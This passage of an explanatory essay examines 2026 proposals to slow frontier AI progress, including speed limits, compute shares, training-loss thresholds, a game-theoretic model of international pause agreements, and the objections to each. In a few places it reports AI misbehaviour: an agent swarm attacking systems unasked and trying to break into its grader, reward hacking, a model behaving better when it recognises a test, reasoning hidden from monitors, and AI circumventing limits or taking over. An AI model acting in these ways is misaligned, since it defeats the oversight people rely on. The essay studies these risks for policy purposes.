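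To compare this threshold with real AI systems, Park and colleagues divided each system's scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold and the comparison are right, people who rely on AI for such work should be on their way to losing most of their ability to do it. That might take decades for skills that fade slowly, so the absence of an obvious collapse by 2026 doesn't refute the model. But the test scores may greatly overstate how much work people can hand over to AI. The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from their model, and accept that existing data support only the model's rates of forgetting.

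Some of those rates are also doubtful. For example, 38 per cent of airline pilots in one study failed certain tests of awareness, and the model treats this as a 38 per cent loss of ability. But a small decline could make many pilots fail if they had started just above the pass mark.

In the model, regular practice without AI helps, but less than the headline percentage makes it seem. When AI capability is 0.90, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raises their ability by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. People would have to do about 40 per cent of tasks unaided to keep their ability above 0.5, which would be a large sacrifice for most employers. On a smaller scale, American aviation regulators already encourage airline pilots to fly manually when their workload is low.

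How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. In the study of students, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints without revealing answers did not lower later exam results. Battu's model also predicts the opposite effect if AI encourages people to explore, for example by suggesting several explanations and asking them to choose. Maintainers who have to explain why an AI-written fix works may become better at judging later fixes, and more likely to notice a bad one, than those who accept every fix.

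Battu proposes an experiment that would help test the theory. Researchers would bring groups of workers to the same level of AI use by different routes, then give them an unfamiliar problem. If only current AI use mattered, the groups should do equally well. If earlier heavy use had reduced workers' ability to adapt, the groups that had used AI heavily would do worse, and extra training should help them catch up.

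## Would limiting the pace of AI progress help, and could it work?

Gary Marchant thought it highly unlikely that anyone would slow down a valuable technology, but in 2026 some of the people building AI asked governments to help them slow its development. Their proposals differ in what they would restrict, how outsiders could check compliance, and how much time each would gain.

### The proposals of 2026

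In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. Anthropic thought this was not inevitable but might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for a slowdown.

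In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability are developed in a given country or worldwide.

Amodei went further in September and called for slower growth in capabilities. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. The other was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

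His plan had three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

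*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a possible law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under the speed limit, a company that trains a model advancing the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on making future models more capable, but could still use older models for that research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic's wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin,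 *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues described in early December, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Like most of the draft's measures, these limits would probably not take effect until 18 months after the law passed.

### Rates, levels and pauses

A rate limit restricts how much AI capability can rise in a given time. A level threshold stops developers at a certain capability level until they meet a condition. A pause stops progress for a period, whatever level it has reached.

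| Proposal | What it restricts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of the newest models in capability research | Rate limit |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Start of one training run | Short pause |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Growth of capabilities | Rate limit |
| Pachocki's common limits | Training loss and other measures | Level threshold |
| AI Futures Project's first option | All improvement of frontier models | Pause |
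| AI Futures Project's compute shares | Computing power for capability research | Indirect rate limit |

These measures would affect a slow institution differently. The school with the three-year delay is 30 marks behind chatbots that improve by 10 marks a year. Halving the rate would eventually reduce the gap to 15 marks. A single six-week pause would reduce it by about one mark for about three years. A threshold that held for three years would let the school catch up completely, though it would start falling behind again when progress resumed.

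The effect of Amodei's speed limit depends on how much each new model helps researchers. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days loses

*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

days of progress, because work continues with the old model. With *g* = 1.5, a 14-day wait costs less than 5 days, and a 90-day wait costs 30. With *g* = 5, the losses are about 11 and 72 days. The limit therefore has more effect when AI becomes much better at improving itself, which is when Amodei most wants one. But the loss for each new model can't exceed the wait.

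Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so the proposed law would matter far more than Anthropic's experiment.

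### A plan for American companies

The AI Futures Project offers four options, which it would introduce mostly in order of difficulty. The first is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it simply by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

The second would let research continue on a smaller scale. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25 per cent. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve capabilities would be paying for discoveries its competitors could also use.

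Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the same difficulty by proposing a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel that work. The definition could exclude activities that use very little computing power.

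As an alternative to the compute shares, companies could be restricted to using models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then get each model before AI companies could use it to build the next one, whereas now the companies use it first. The fourth option is to limit risk, for example to a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that could show it was safe could advance quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option in theory, but admits that the judgements would be subjective and that companies would press assessors to be lenient.

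A risk of one per cent a month would be very high by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition only about once in a billion flight-hours. The one per cent figure comes from an example in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the best available regulation reduces that to 40 per cent. Someone who accepted those numbers might well ask, as Häggström does, why anyone should continue developing AI at all. The reason given in the plan is that other countries would continue anyway.

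### Can training loss serve as a limit?

Any limit on capabilities needs a measure of them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is low if the model usually gave a high probability to the piece that came next. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent for the correct piece, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50 per cent.

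Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of this kind. He expects more such abilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then. He therefore wants companies to stop at each shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. An advantage of loss is that developers can measure it before the second stage of training.

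OpenAI published figures for 13 models to support the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the recent trend continued, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Companies would have to agree on a limit by early 2027 for it to take effect before models reach the range that worries Pachocki.

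The trend may be less dramatic than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the change in slope is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives them in detail. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

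He first objects that loss does not capture the second stage of training. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws the same contrast between GPT-4o and o3. This is a good argument against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measures. More worryingly, Larsen and colleagues think present models may already be good enough for the second stage alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit.

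Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could, for instance, change the last part of pretraining without weakening the finished product. To lower a capability score, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, which auditors are more likely to detect.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Mistakes in the rewards can teach it to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best (2.67). Kaplan suggests that models with stronger pretraining learn good behaviour more reliably.

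He acknowledges that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models reason without writing their thoughts down, which makes them harder to monitor. The two companies disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and the published data can't show who is right.

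The companies' loss figures also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 160 pieces with an average of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second appears much better. Companies could avoid this by measuring total loss on the same text and dividing it by the number of letters. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily prepare the text.

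Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI does by itself. Embedded evaluators would check unreleased models as well as released ones. The unreleased November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, while Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so a rule that covered only released models would have missed that gain.

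A combination of measures is harder to game than a single number, but it doesn't settle what happens when the measures disagree. Companies could argue for months about how to weight them. A simple rule might be to stop a model when any one measure reaches its limit, though this would sometimes stop a harmless one.

### How long could rivals keep an agreement?

A country that slows down may lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

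The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The danger at any moment combines state risk and transition risk, and safety research reduces both:

danger = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk, *k* × speed is the transition risk, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. As in the earlier case where *n* = 1, slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the total transition risk. It helps only because people learn more before each step. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

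If both countries agreed to pause, each would gain, but each could gain more by advancing in secret. Inspectors would have to detect a secret project early enough for the other country to respond. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret project would need less time the later it started. The follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later.

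A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring. When the warning time falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

| Conditions | How long the agreement remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Main example, with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
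| Main example, with monitoring at twice the cost | It never becomes worthwhile |

The AI Futures Project's long-term proposal, Plan A, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. At 60 months, this pause is almost twice as long as the best result in the table. However, the table's limit comes from assuming that countries keep adding computing power. If they also agreed to stop adding chips, warning time would no longer shrink for this reason, but inspectors would have to find hidden data centres.

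Gan's numbers are for a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of real countries. Several, including the 12 months and the 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, come from the AI Futures Project's own example, so the model can't confirm them. It also assumes that a country that detects cheating will restart development. The dates are less reliable than the general point that, if computing power keeps growing, an agreement that was safe in its first year may not be safe in its third.

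### Objections and replies

**One objection is that another country would overtake the United States.** The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. The United States could speed up again before then. Poor security already weakens the lead, since China could steal a new model soon after an American company built it. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China. These replies justify a delay of months, but not one of several years, which would require China's agreement.

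Slowing only one country can increase the danger to everyone. Gan models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. In this model, a monthly limit on risk and a rule against using recent models for research both make the leader safer but raise the total risk of catastrophe. Both policies slow the leader most at high levels of capability, where the follower can catch up. The AI Futures Project prefers delay at that stage because more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan and the AI Futures Project place the delay at the same stage but disagree about its effect, mainly because Gan assumes the follower keeps racing.

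**Unused advances may arrive all at once.** A company that can't train a better AI model may still discover how to build one, then catch up quickly when the limit ends. In the earlier model of transition risk, where yearly risk grows with the square of the speed, a year's pause followed by a year at double speed carries twice the transition risk of two years at normal speed. The pause would then increase the risk unless people used it to cut the danger of each step by at least half.

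Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every proposal would allow a jump in AI progress once the limits were lifted. Companies would accumulate better algorithms under a limit on loss, and chips under a limit on computing power for research. But Larsen and colleagues argue that companies might never fully catch up to where they would have been otherwise, especially if governments lifted the limits gradually. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, which would reduce the jump, though this research is harder to inspect than a training run.

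Growth in computing power can also weaken a rate limit while it is in force. In Gan's model, a company normally spends half its computing power on capability research. If the AI Futures Project's compute shares cut this to 10 per cent, counting the useful discoveries that come from safety research, progress would be about 2.2 times slower at first. Growth in computing power would cancel that slowdown after roughly 14 months, so the permitted share would have to keep falling to maintain it.

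**Delaying AI could let people die whom it would have saved.** Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as a 0.75 percentage point increase in the risk of human extinction. On that extreme assumption, someone who expects a year's delay to reduce the risk by 0.1 points should oppose it, while someone who expects a reduction of 10 points should support it. The comparison leaves out future generations, which would favour delay if counted, and people's quality of life, which might not.

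The actual harm from a delay is probably smaller, since medicines still need trials after AI helps to design them. Some forms of pacing would also bring the benefits of existing models sooner. Hospitals and laboratories could make more use of these models if companies had to devote 70 per cent of their computing power to serving customers. A slower pace might also protect later progress by making a serious AI disaster less likely. After such a disaster, governments could pass hurried laws that restrict useful systems along with dangerous ones.

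**AI companies are writing their own rules.** Those that propose limits are competitors, and they also choose what to measure and run many of the tests. A threshold that applies to every company lets those behind catch up with the leader, whereas a limit on the rate of progress tends to keep them in the same order. A company's preferred limit may therefore suit its market position, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

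Voluntary steps can still spread from one company to another. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. But disclosing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race, and that its standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei himself wants a federal law that sets minimum standards, leaves states free to go further and does not weaken companies' liability for harm. If Congress passed such a law, it would answer much of the objection.

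### Would anyone use the time?

Amodei thinks the best argument against slowing down in 2023 was that models were too weak to deceive people or act effectively on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous AI. By 2026, he argues, models had become capable enough to show what can go wrong, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that slowing down would give society more time for public debate.

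His answer is more convincing for AI companies than for governments. Companies already have safety researchers, models for them to study and computing power to give them. But he doesn't show how much safer a year of research would make AI. One way to check would be to track what share of their computing power companies devote to safety, which Anthropic has begun to report, and whether outside evaluators find fewer serious faults.

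Governments have used extra time well when they had a clear task. Programmers repaired systems with the Y2K bug before 2000, and countries tightened the ozone treaty within three years of signing it. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than 13 years without agreement on binding rules. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, which gave it 16 more months to finish the missing standards. The results will be some of the most direct evidence of whether institutions use extra time well, but none of these cases shows what they would do if AI itself slowed down.

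The delays under discussion are also short compared with the time institutions take to act. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Illinois needed five months to pass a law with much of its content copied from other states, and will need another 18 months to start the audits. A wait of 60 to 90 days could let evaluators examine a new model before developers use it to help build the next one, but it wouldn't give a legislature time to respond.

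Pachocki's proposal gives companies a reason to use the time, because they could not go further until they met the milestone, whereas a pause with a fixed end date would end whether or not anyone had learned anything. The same principle could apply to governments. For example, a limit might last until a regulator had enough trained staff to inspect every frontier developer. But a government that wanted to keep the limit could choose not to hire the staff, so the law would also need a deadline for hiring them.
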